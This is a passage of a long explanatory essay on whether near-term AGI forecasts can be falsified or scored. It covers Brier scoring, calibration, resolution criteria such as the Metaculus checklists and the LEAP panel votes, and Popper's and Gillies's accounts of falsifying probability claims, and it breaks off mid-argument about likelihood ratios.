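# Can short-term AGI forecasts be tested? Falsification, scoring and the limits of forecasting evidence

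## What a claim about near-term AGI says, and what it means to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about the threshold, and nearly everyone who predicts a date for AGI either writes their own definition or gives none. They disagree even more about the date. Estimates published since late 2025 range from a probability well under 0.1% that AGI arrives by the end of 2032 to about 50% that it arrives before 2028. Investors, regulators and people choosing a career consult these estimates, so they have reason to ask what could show that an estimate is wrong.

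Suppose Anna gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving before the end of 2030, and Ben gives it 9%. If it doesn't arrive, both can say with some justification that they were right, because both thought it probably wouldn't. But Ben's probability was nine times Anna's, and a government deciding how much to spend on preparation might have treated the two claims quite differently. It would be strange if the outcome had no bearing on whose probability was better. How much it has depends on what each claim committed its author to and on what people mean by testing it.

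### Four kinds of claim

Some people flatly predict that AGI will or won't arrive by a certain date. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual State of AI Report and grades his own predictions a year later. The last of the nine entries in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), published on 8 October, reads in full: "AGI 2027." Gary Marcus predicted the opposite in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*: "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." The outcome can directly contradict either prediction, because Benaich is wrong if 2027 ends without AGI and Marcus is wrong if AGI arrives that year.

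That assumes people can tell whether AGI has arrived, but Benaich's entry doesn't define it. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), expects that a year from now one person will say AGI is already here, another will say it is still far off, and neither can be proved wrong. Lee compares the entry with one from the year before, which predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Agents did buy things, but the evidence established neither figure, so the entry was graded a miss. Without the thresholds, Benaich could have argued that it was a hit. Lee also suggests in Benaich's defence that choosing a definition of AGI largely determines the answer, so leaving it undefined may be the honest choice. That is a fair point about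 the word "AGI", but the prediction still rules out nothing until someone supplies a definition.

Anna and Ben made a different sort of claim, a probability for a window, or fixed period. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) wrote on 8 November 2025 of "significantly less than a 1 in 1,000 chance" of AGI before the end of 2032. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. No outcome strictly contradicts either claim, because only a probability of 0% or 100% rules anything out. If AGI arrived in 2029, Bouchard could reply that events with a probability of one in a thousand do sometimes happen. Most people would rightly find that reply unsatisfying, but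 the forecast had not excluded AGI.

Giving probabilities at least makes it clear whether two people disagree. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, answered Lifland's group by saying he didn't think its forecast was likely to come true. Someone who put the probability at 30% or at 2% could say that. At 30% he would be five percentage points below the bottom of the group's range, while at 2% he would have quite different expectations for the next year. Whether a forecast can be tested also depends on its conditions. Lifland and colleagues expect an earlier milestone in 2027, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers, but only if nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments or companies do, the forecast no longer applies and can't be scored.

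A distribution over arrival dates gives a probability for each window of time. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures imply a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2027 but by 2034, and another 25% that it comes after 2045 or never. Since he left some probability on every future period, no arrival date can contradict the forecast as a whole.

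Readers often mistake a distribution for a flat prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman in that year. On 22 November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, with the remaining 49% going to later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median, the first year by which the running total passes half, is 2031. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a critic who knew only the mode would call this forecaster wrong, though the forecaster had given that outcome an 85% chance.

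Another kind of claim is only that near-term AGI cannot be ruled out. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that expert opinion "can neither rule out nor rule in AGI soon". This conclusion is about the quality of the present evidence, so it is consistent both with AGI in 2028 and with no AGI by 2060. Events can't settle it, so a critic has to challenge the evidence itself, for instance by arguing that some group of experts deserves more trust than the review allows.

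The statement that near-term AGI "cannot be ruled out" does have a practical use. The review compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode. A sensible passenger would take that risk seriously even though the experts disagree. But the comparison works because 30% is a large number, and "cannot be ruled out" is equally true of a one-in-a-million chance. Anyone who wants others to act on the statement should therefore give at least a lower bound. "At least 5% by 2030", for example, is a claim about a window, and others can treat it as one.

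### Falsifying, scoring and checking calibration

A claim is falsified, or shown to be wrong, when something it rules out happens. "AGI will arrive in 2027", with AGI defined, rules out every other year. A forecast of "a 9% chance of AGI before the end of 2030" allows for both outcomes, so neither AGI in 2029 nor its absence at the end of 2030 can falsify it.

To score a forecast, the scorer waits for the window to close, records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and uses a formula to turn the stated probability and the outcome into a penalty. One common formula, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 gets some penalty whatever happens, so a penalty alone doesn't show that the forecaster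 made a mistake. Comparing it with another forecaster's penalty on the same question is more informative, but the result on a single question still depends a lot on luck. A scorer can handle a distribution in the same way, one window at a time. Flat predictions are harder to score because they don't state a probability. To score Marcus, someone would have to read his sentence as 0%, and he may only have meant that AGI in 2027 was very unlikely.

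A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen, and the forecaster's other probabilities should match the outcomes in the same way. Checking this requires many forecasts, because a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated by itself.

Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still get different scores. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster says "30%" every morning. Another says "90%" on a quarter of mornings and "10%" on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the mornings with the higher forecast and 10% of the others. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier penalty of 0.21 and the second has one of 0.09. The second forecaster is also more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

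Counting hits is a separate exercise, and it doesn't show on its own how good a forecaster is, although people often present it as if it did. Of the 69 predictions that the State of AI Report has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a strict hit rate of 48%. Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. These figures don't show that Marcus is twice as good a forecaster, because each side graded itself and the predictions weren't equally hard. One of the report's hits was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when the leader managed 1.45 million. Most importantly, the report's predictions came without probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be very poor for someone who was 95% sure of each prediction, but about right for someone who gave each a 50% chance.

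Calibration is especially hard to check for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a first arrival can happen only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Anyone checking an AGI forecaster's calibration today has to use that person's record on other questions, which may not carry over to AGI.

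Separating the three tests makes Anna and Ben's disagreement easier to resolve. If "I was right" means "events did not contradict me", both can say it, and both could have said it if AGI had arrived. If it means "my number did better", Anna has the stronger case, because a scoring rule gives her a slightly smaller penalty than Ben, though her penalty would have been larger than his if AGI had arrived. If either of them means "my probabilities are trustworthy", the outcome at the end of 2030 is only one of the many data points needed to check that.

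### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Some of the best-known figures come from organised forecasting. In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to the same set of questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. Metaculus is an online platform that combines its users' forecasts on each question into a published figure. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 participants made forecasts about long-run threats to humanity, including AI. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*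 (2026) reports the LEAP figures used below, which come from a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | about autumn 2026 | A system that meets the weaker of two standards | Median September 2027 |
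| Metaculus, "general AI" | about autumn 2026 | A system that passes a four-part test, robotics included | Median November 2030; middle half of the distribution March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | AI that outdoes strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
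| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Bouchard | November 2025 | AI that learns quickly and efficiently, as people do | Well under 0.1% before the end of 2032 |

The LEAP medians need some care. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists; the median answer was 80% in both groups. They then gave a year on the assumption that this happens. So 2050 isn't the year by which the median expert thinks AGI as likely as not. Multiplying the two medians puts the chance at about 40% by 2050, and at about 20% by 2039, the year by which experts gave a 25% chance on the same assumption. (The product is rough, since the median person on one question need not be the median person on the other.)

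The Metaculus medians go out of date sooner. Around June 2026 the platform's median for general AI was February 2033, and within a few months it had moved more than two years earlier. Forecasters should revise when they learn something, but this makes "the Metaculus forecast" a series of different claims, and anyone testing one has to specify its date. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the people who answer the AGI question are unusually interested in AI, which would make them an unrepresentative sample.

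Comparing the forecasts over the same period narrows the gap between them, but it remains large. The Metaculus probability of AGI before the end of 2030 is slightly over 50%. Alexander's is between 25% and 50%, and that of the LEAP experts must be below 20%. Bouchard's is under 0.1% even for a period ending two years later, less than a five-hundredth of the Metaculus figure.

Part of this disagreement surely comes from different definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues judge that definitions explain some of the disagreement about timelines but leave a substantial part unexplained, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. It is hard to say how much of the gap between Metaculus and Bouchard comes from definitions while they are forecasting different events.

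## Deciding whether AGI has arrived

Anna and Ben can compare their forecasts at the end of 2030 only if they agree on whether AGI exists by then. They should choose a way of deciding now, while neither knows whom it will favour. Forecasters call the written conditions that decide a question its "resolution criteria", and say the question "resolves" when someone applies them and records a yes or a no.

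Good criteria for deciding whether AGI has arrived should lead two honest people with the same facts to the same answer, and a yes should mean that the thing people cared about has happened. It's easy to meet one of these requirements and miss the other. People can readily agree on whether an AI has scored 90% on a particular exam, but a yes may not mean much. The claim that "AI is as intelligent as people" is closer to what most of us want to know, but we could easily disagree about whether it's true.

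### Checklists

The best-known checklist decides Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI", *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by Anthony (2020). To count, an AI system has to do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The standard is the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chat programs.
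- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to know which of the two is too big.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam (a score of 600 in 2016). The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
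- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to do all four, so a developer can't pass by bolting a chatbot onto a separate game-playing program.

AI systems have arguably passed most of the tests on this list. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only Montezuma's Revenge. Those are three different systems and the question requires a single one, but a newer model could very probably pass all three tests.

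AI has since far exceeded the list's other requirements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The checklist requires only the marks of a good school student. Astra also does well at unfamiliar games. It needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles with no instructions, where players have to work out the goal by trying things. But on 4 September the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous site that grades public predictions about AI, still listed the arrival of weakly general AI as pending. This seems to be mainly because of the checklist's requirement that the AI play a video game from 1984.

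Nobody has much reason to remove that obstacle, since a developer gains little publicity from showing that its best model can play an old Atari game under these exact conditions. The other items face similar obstacles. Companies train their chatbots to admit to being AI and to refuse certain requests, so a judge in a Turing test can expose one by asking for something it will refuse. A company could probably train a model to pass, but the question stays open until someone builds such a system. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so an outsider can't check that a model saw fewer than ten SAT exams.

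The forecasts suggest that something other than AI's abilities is delaying the resolution of Metaculus's question on weakly general AI. When a user of the betting site Manifold opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One bettor gave "Montezuma's revenge" and the "unified system" requirement as reasons for betting on no. The date passed, and by late October 2025 the median was October 2027. On Metaculus's more recent list it was September 2027, only about six weeks earlier. Between the same two readings, the median for the platform's stricter AGI question moved from June 2033 to November 2030. It's odd for the harder milestone to come two and a half years closer while the easier one hardly moves. The most likely explanation is that forecasters on the weaker question are now partly guessing when somebody will bother to run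 the test.

Two honest judges might disagree about whether the Montezuma item has been met, and even about what it is for. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes several days of testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. It concludes that Operator satisfied the criterion "per its original intention", although the agent struggled with the exact challenge. Someone who had bet on no would rightly object that the criterion specifies a number of rooms and a number of hours in order to avoid arguments about intentions.

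Numerical criteria don't always prevent disputes either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. If a checklist had required 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the software, it would have been defensible to say either that Astra met the requirement or that it didn't. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, had similar difficulty judging a prediction for 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) recalls deciding in the summer that events had clearly refuted the prediction, then finding the matter "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed".

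Metaculus's stricter question, about "general AI", is meant to make a yes stronger evidence that AGI has arrived. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and is adversarial, meaning that the judges ask hard questions designed to unmask the machine. It must also average 90% on a wide-ranging question-and-answer test, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. To rule out a loose collection of specialised programs, the question also requires the system to be able to explain its reasoning or report its progress as it works.

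This list is much better, but the model car could easily become another Montezuma's Revenge. An AI that did every office job but couldn't handle small plastic parts would leave the question open, though office workers would have little doubt that something had arrived. The criteria could also be too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* let people bet on whether the market's creator would decline to call the system that met them AGI, for instance because it was too rigid to acquire truly new abilities. The market stood at 76%. Very few people had traded in it, so that figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

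The stricter question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the listed criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Metaculus administrators also decide whether a Turing test was well designed. These provisions let the question resolve even if nobody runs one of the tests, but they bring back human judgement.

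### A named judge

The XPT, the forecasting tournament of 2022, relied on human judgement from the start. It asked participants whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. (The tournament had a checklist question as well, with another two-hour adversarial Turing test.)

Letting Bostrom's judgment resolve the question has advantages. He can take account of abilities that nobody thought to list in 2022, and he can ignore an Atari game that no system has played. People can also easily agree on whether the question has resolved, since they only have to check what he said. But the hard part, deciding what counts as AGI, is now left to him. To know what a yes would mean, we need to know whether another well-informed and honest person would have said the same.

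The reaction to Astra suggests that the verdict depends heavily on who is judging. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of AGI that "for me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The consultancy Forrester had published a definition 13 months earlier, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) declared that Astra met it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but disputed that it was AGI, because he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") also disputed that it was AGI, partly because of its reliability. Astra could work alone for 12 hours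 on tasks where it succeeded half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time.

If Anna and Ben had named Brockman as their judge, their question would have resolved yes more than four years early, while with Marcus it would still be open. Brockman and Huang have products to sell, and a bettor on the Manifold market about weak AGI refused to accept a verdict by "industry experts" for this reason. But people can also look at the same results and sincerely disagree if they care about different things. Huxiu lists four incompatible ideas of what AGI is about: economic value, efficient learning, a profile of cognitive abilities, and the acceleration of research. The article also argues that the dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived, because people would stop arguing if it had. I doubt that follows, since people can keep disagreeing about a definition however much AI progresses.

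OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a contract in which the arrival of AGI triggered certain terms. Huxiu reports that a fixed end date has replaced the trigger, and that Brockman now describes AGI as more of a spiritual concept. Whatever the companies' reasons for the change, a date is easier to verify than the arrival of AGI.

When a named person decides whether AGI has arrived, forecasters also have to predict that person's decision. Bostrom's standards may be higher or lower than most people's. He may prefer to say that AGI is arriving by degrees, and if the forecast covers several decades, he may die before giving an answer. Someone could be quite sure that AI will do all office work by 2030 and still put a low probability on Bostrom declaring by then that AGI has arrived.

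### A panel vote

A panel's verdict depends less on one person's standards or health than a single judge's does. A majority vote of the panel decides LEAP's question about AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists a definition to apply. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in each mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

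The standard is the performance of professionals in 2025, so it won't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The cost cap excludes a system that does the work of a $50-an-hour accountant for $300 an hour, which would be a remarkable achievement but wouldn't put many accountants out of work. A system that met this definition would be much closer to what people usually mean by AGI than one that met only the criteria in Metaculus's weaker question.

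Getting judges to agree is harder. No one is likely to test an AI against the top tenth of professionals in every occupation, so panellists will have to rely on impressions. The word "every" could also divide them, because a strict reader would vote no if AI fell short in a single occupation. A footnote in the institute's own summary of the results defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI that was better than 95% of professionals at everything, but never better than the best of them, would meet the first definition but not the second.

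The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the panel in 2025 as a three-year project. To settle a question about the period before 2100, someone will have to keep the panel going, or replace its members, long after the three years end.

### When a vote share is not a probability

An earlier LEAP question shows that even the organisers of a panel vote can misread its forecasts. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write respectable short stories and unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at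 the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched actual progress. The experts' average answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The institute reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, although the question had asked for a share of the panel's votes rather than a probability.

Bouchard (2025) raised several objections that November in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, including that the institute had dropped the words "best match" when it presented the results. The omission matters because a respondent who expected AI to stagnate would still have to choose "slow", the nearest of the three scenarios, without expecting anything like it to happen. One of the report's authors accepted the point and promised to revise the text.

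Bouchard, who had described the slow scenario as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", also thought it was far too ambitious to be the lowest option and might raise people's expectations. The author replied that "best match" covered slower progress and that other LEAP questions allowed for very little change. He added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. If careful readers in 2025 could disagree this much about one page of text, the 2030 vote will partly measure how people interpret the text.

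The most serious objection, which Bouchard set out on 20 November, was that the panellists had predicted shares of a vote rather than probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well think that victory is nearly certain, rather than 55% likely.

To see how far apart the two numbers can be, suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a probability *p*. If it happens, the panellist expects a share *a* of the panel to vote "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share *b* will vote "rapid" anyway. The expected vote share is then *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. Here are three imaginary panellists who would all answer 23%:

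| Panellist | Probability of rapid progress | Share voting "rapid" if it happens | Share voting "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Dev | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Emma | 46% | 50% | 0% | 23% |

Dev thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of the panel to report it even if it doesn't happen. Emma thinks it is nearly as likely as not but expects half of the panel to deny it even if it does. Only Clara's answer equals the probability she gives to rapid progress, because she expects every panellist to recognise what has happened.

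Clara's assumption is sensible for some events. Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted again. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so the expected share is almost equal to the probability of an eruption. But even here people can answer differently. The institute scored predictions by their squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer, so a panellist who thinks an eruption has a 51% probability should say about 51%. Bouchard had assumed that panellists should report the most likely result, which would be 100%.

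The institute's author defended the design as an established way of rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The design gives the institute something to score in 2030, which a plain question about "rapid progress" would not. But the answers still aren't probabilities, and some panellists had misunderstood the question. One forecaster, who had earlier urged Bouchard to take the 23% seriously, admitted that he had read it as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

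A blogger called titotal raised the argument with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same correction to its public announcement. A few days later titotal published a full explanation, and suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario and asking the scoreable question about the panel separately. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the error didn't greatly affect the report's findings, since other evidence supported them. He may be right about the report as a whole, which covered 18 questions. But rewording the report can't reveal what each panellist meant by their answer, so the 23% figure is very weak evidence of how probable they thought rapid progress was.

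The AGI question of 2026 avoids this mistake, because it asks for the probability of a yes-or-no event, a majority vote. But forecasters are still predicting what a panel will decide, not whether AGI will exist, and the difference matters most to those who think AGI is unlikely. Suppose Anna gives AGI a 1% chance, and believes that a majority would recognise it 95% of the time if it existed and wrongly declare it 5% of the time if it didn't. Her probability of a yes vote is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. Ben, who gives AGI a 9% chance and makes the same assumptions about the panel, should forecast about 13%. Their probabilities differ by a factor of nine for AGI but only by a factor of about two for the vote, and most of Anna's 6% is the chance that the panel declares AGI when it doesn't exist.

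### How much the definition moves the answer

Forecast dates can depend heavily on how a milestone is defined. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about two milestones, publishing the results in a journal in 2025. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant the same for every occupation. Researchers gave the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116.

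On one natural reading, an occupation is just a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts surprised the people who ran the survey. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard thought it reasonable to dispute that doing every task is equivalent to doing every occupation. A job may well involve more than its tasks, such as deciding which to do next. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them. The wording probably led researchers to imagine different things.

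AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions, one about tasks and the other about occupations. This is fairer than quoting only the earlier date, as people tend to do, but it makes the forecast harder to test because the combined date isn't a prediction of either event. If machines can do every task by 2060 but researchers still disagree about whether all occupations can be automated, there is no obvious way to score the combined forecast.

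### "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report's prediction for 2027 does not define AGI. Benaich published it about a month after Brockman, Huang and Forrester had declared that AGI was already here. If they were right, his prediction was out of date when it appeared. Under Metaculus's weaker list, a few weeks' work on an Atari game in 2027 could be enough to make it come true. Under LEAP's definition, AI would have to overtake leading professionals in every office occupation within about a year. Benaich grades his own predictions, so he will be the named judge of this one.

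Benaich could still choose a standard before the year ends. AGI Society describes one candidate, a list of ten very different tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If Benaich accepted the list, he and Marcus, who predicted the opposite, would at least be using the same standard.

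## What a single window without AGI can and cannot refute

Suppose Anna and Ben have agreed on a definition of AGI and a panel to apply it, and at the end of 2030 the panel votes that AGI has not arrived. Anna had given AGI a 1% chance of arriving by then, and Ben had given it 9%. The vote favours Anna's forecast, but only slightly, whereas an arrival would have counted heavily against it.

### Popper's problem

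The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. But he admitted in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that probability claims "do not rule out anything observable". Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair, and it lands heads on every toss. After a few dozen tosses we would all abandon the claim, but the tosses don't logically contradict it. A fair coin has some chance of producing any finite run of heads, and in a long enough series we should even expect such runs.

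Popper also gave an extreme example of this. If particles only ever moved at random and the universe lasted long enough, there would almost certainly be a period in which they all happened to move as the law of gravity requires, and we might be living in it. No observation can refute this story, and a similar one could "explain" any other regularity equally well. Popper thought such speculation had no significance for science. A forecaster who answers every surprise by saying that unlikely things sometimes happen is reasoning in the same way on a smaller scale.

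Physicists nevertheless reject probability claims all the time. Popper explained this as a methodological decision, not required by logic alone, to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. In his account, scientists agree never to explain an effect they can reproduce at will as a series of accidents. A single improbable result isn't enough to reject a claim. A physicist who once saw the molecules of a gas crowd into part of their container couldn't make it happen again, and so could never decide whether it was real or an observational error.

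This works well for gases and coins, but nobody can repeat the years 2026 to 2030 to see whether AGI arrives each time. Popper's version of the rule therefore doesn't apply to Anna's forecast.

### Gillies's falsifying rule

In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies published a more explicit rule, which Popper welcomed the following year as "a most important contribution". Before looking at the result, the tester chooses a set of results that is very improbable under the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the actual result falls in that set. Many scientists limit the set's probability to 5%. For example, a fair coin has less than a 4% chance of giving fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads in 100 tosses, so a tester who chose those results would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair after 65 heads.

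A single window has only two possible results. Anna's forecast gives "no AGI" a probability of 99%, so that result isn't improbable enough to reject her forecast. The absence of AGI at the end of 2030 would reject only forecasts above 95%, so it can't reject a forecast of 1%, 10% or 50%. The arrival of AGI would reject Anna's forecast, which gave it a probability of 1%, and Bouchard's, which was even lower. Bouchard couldn't then reply that such things occasionally happen, because anyone who adopts the rule gives up that reply.

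Neither result is improbable enough to reject Ben's forecast of 10%. The same is true of any other forecast between 5% and 95%, including the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave to the automation of white-collar work before 2028. That doesn't make these forecasts better than Anna's, which runs a greater risk of being rejected.

If AGI fails to arrive, Anna's forecast will have passed only a weak test. Genin (2022), in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, describes a stricter standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos: evidence severely tests a hypothesis only if less favourable evidence would very probably have turned up had the hypothesis been false. If the true chance of AGI was 10% rather than Anna's 1%, there was still a 90% chance that it would not arrive.

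Allowing for the panel's mistakes, Anna gave a yes vote a probability of about 6%. That is above the limit, so even a yes vote wouldn't reject her forecast. Like the physicist, she could say that the observation may have been wrong. To rule out this excuse, she and Ben would need a panel that is less likely to vote yes by mistake.

Gillies's rule also leaves the tester some awkward choices. The 5% limit is a convention, and if the limit were 0.5%, AGI's arrival would not falsify Anna's forecast. The choice of region can matter even more. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in each of the next 25 years. Whichever year it arrives, a critic could point out that the forecast gave that year only a 4% chance. Fixing the region in advance prevents this, but one tester might choose the first year and another the last, so they would reject the forecast in different circumstances.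 Genin traces this objection to the statistician Jerzy Neyman and the philosopher Michael Redhead, and concludes that any answer to when a result falsifies a hypothesis is at least partly arbitrary.

Genin suggests asking whether a hypothesis is falsifiable before asking whether anyone has falsified it. Roughly, a hypothesis is falsifiable if a test can keep the chance of wrongly rejecting it as low as we like and, if the hypothesis is false, becomes almost certain to reject it as the sample grows. "This coin is fair" meets this standard because we can keep tossing the coin. "AGI has a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030" doesn't, because there is only one window to observe.

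### Comparing two forecasts

We can compare Anna's forecast with Ben's instead of asking whether to reject it. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecast gave the observed outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. Anna gave a 99% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive and Ben gave 90%, so if it doesn't arrive, the ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 in Anna's favour. If it does arrive, the ratio is 0.10/0.01 = 10 in Ben's favour.

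Suppose an onlooker starts out 50% confident that Anna's number is right and 50% confident that Ben's is. If the window closes without AGI, the onlooker's confidence in Anna would rise to about 52%. If AGI arrives, their confidence in Ben would rise to about 91%. Even if Ben's 10% is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that the window will close without AGI and the evidence will lean slightly towards Anna. So the absence of AGI in 2030 would do little to vindicate the sceptics, because it would probably have happened even if Ben were right.

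More windows would help. If Anna says 1% and Ben says 10% for every new window, whatever happened in the earlier ones, the ratios multiply. After two empty windows the evidence favours Anna by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and after ten by about 2.6. Reaching 20 to 1, which is roughly as demanding as the 5% limit, takes 32 empty windows. At about four years per window, they would have to wait until the middle of the next century. Separating 1% from 0.1% by the same ratio would take about 330 empty windows, or over 1,300 years, because each one favours the lower number by only 0.999/0.99, or 1.009.

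AGI could also arrive too late for the overall evidence to favour Ben. If it arrived in the 26th window, the 25 empty windows before it would favour Anna by almost 11 to 1, slightly more than the arrival would favour Ben. When forecasters repeat the same claim for each window, whether AGI eventually arrives is therefore only part of the evidence.

An empty window is more informative about bold forecasts:

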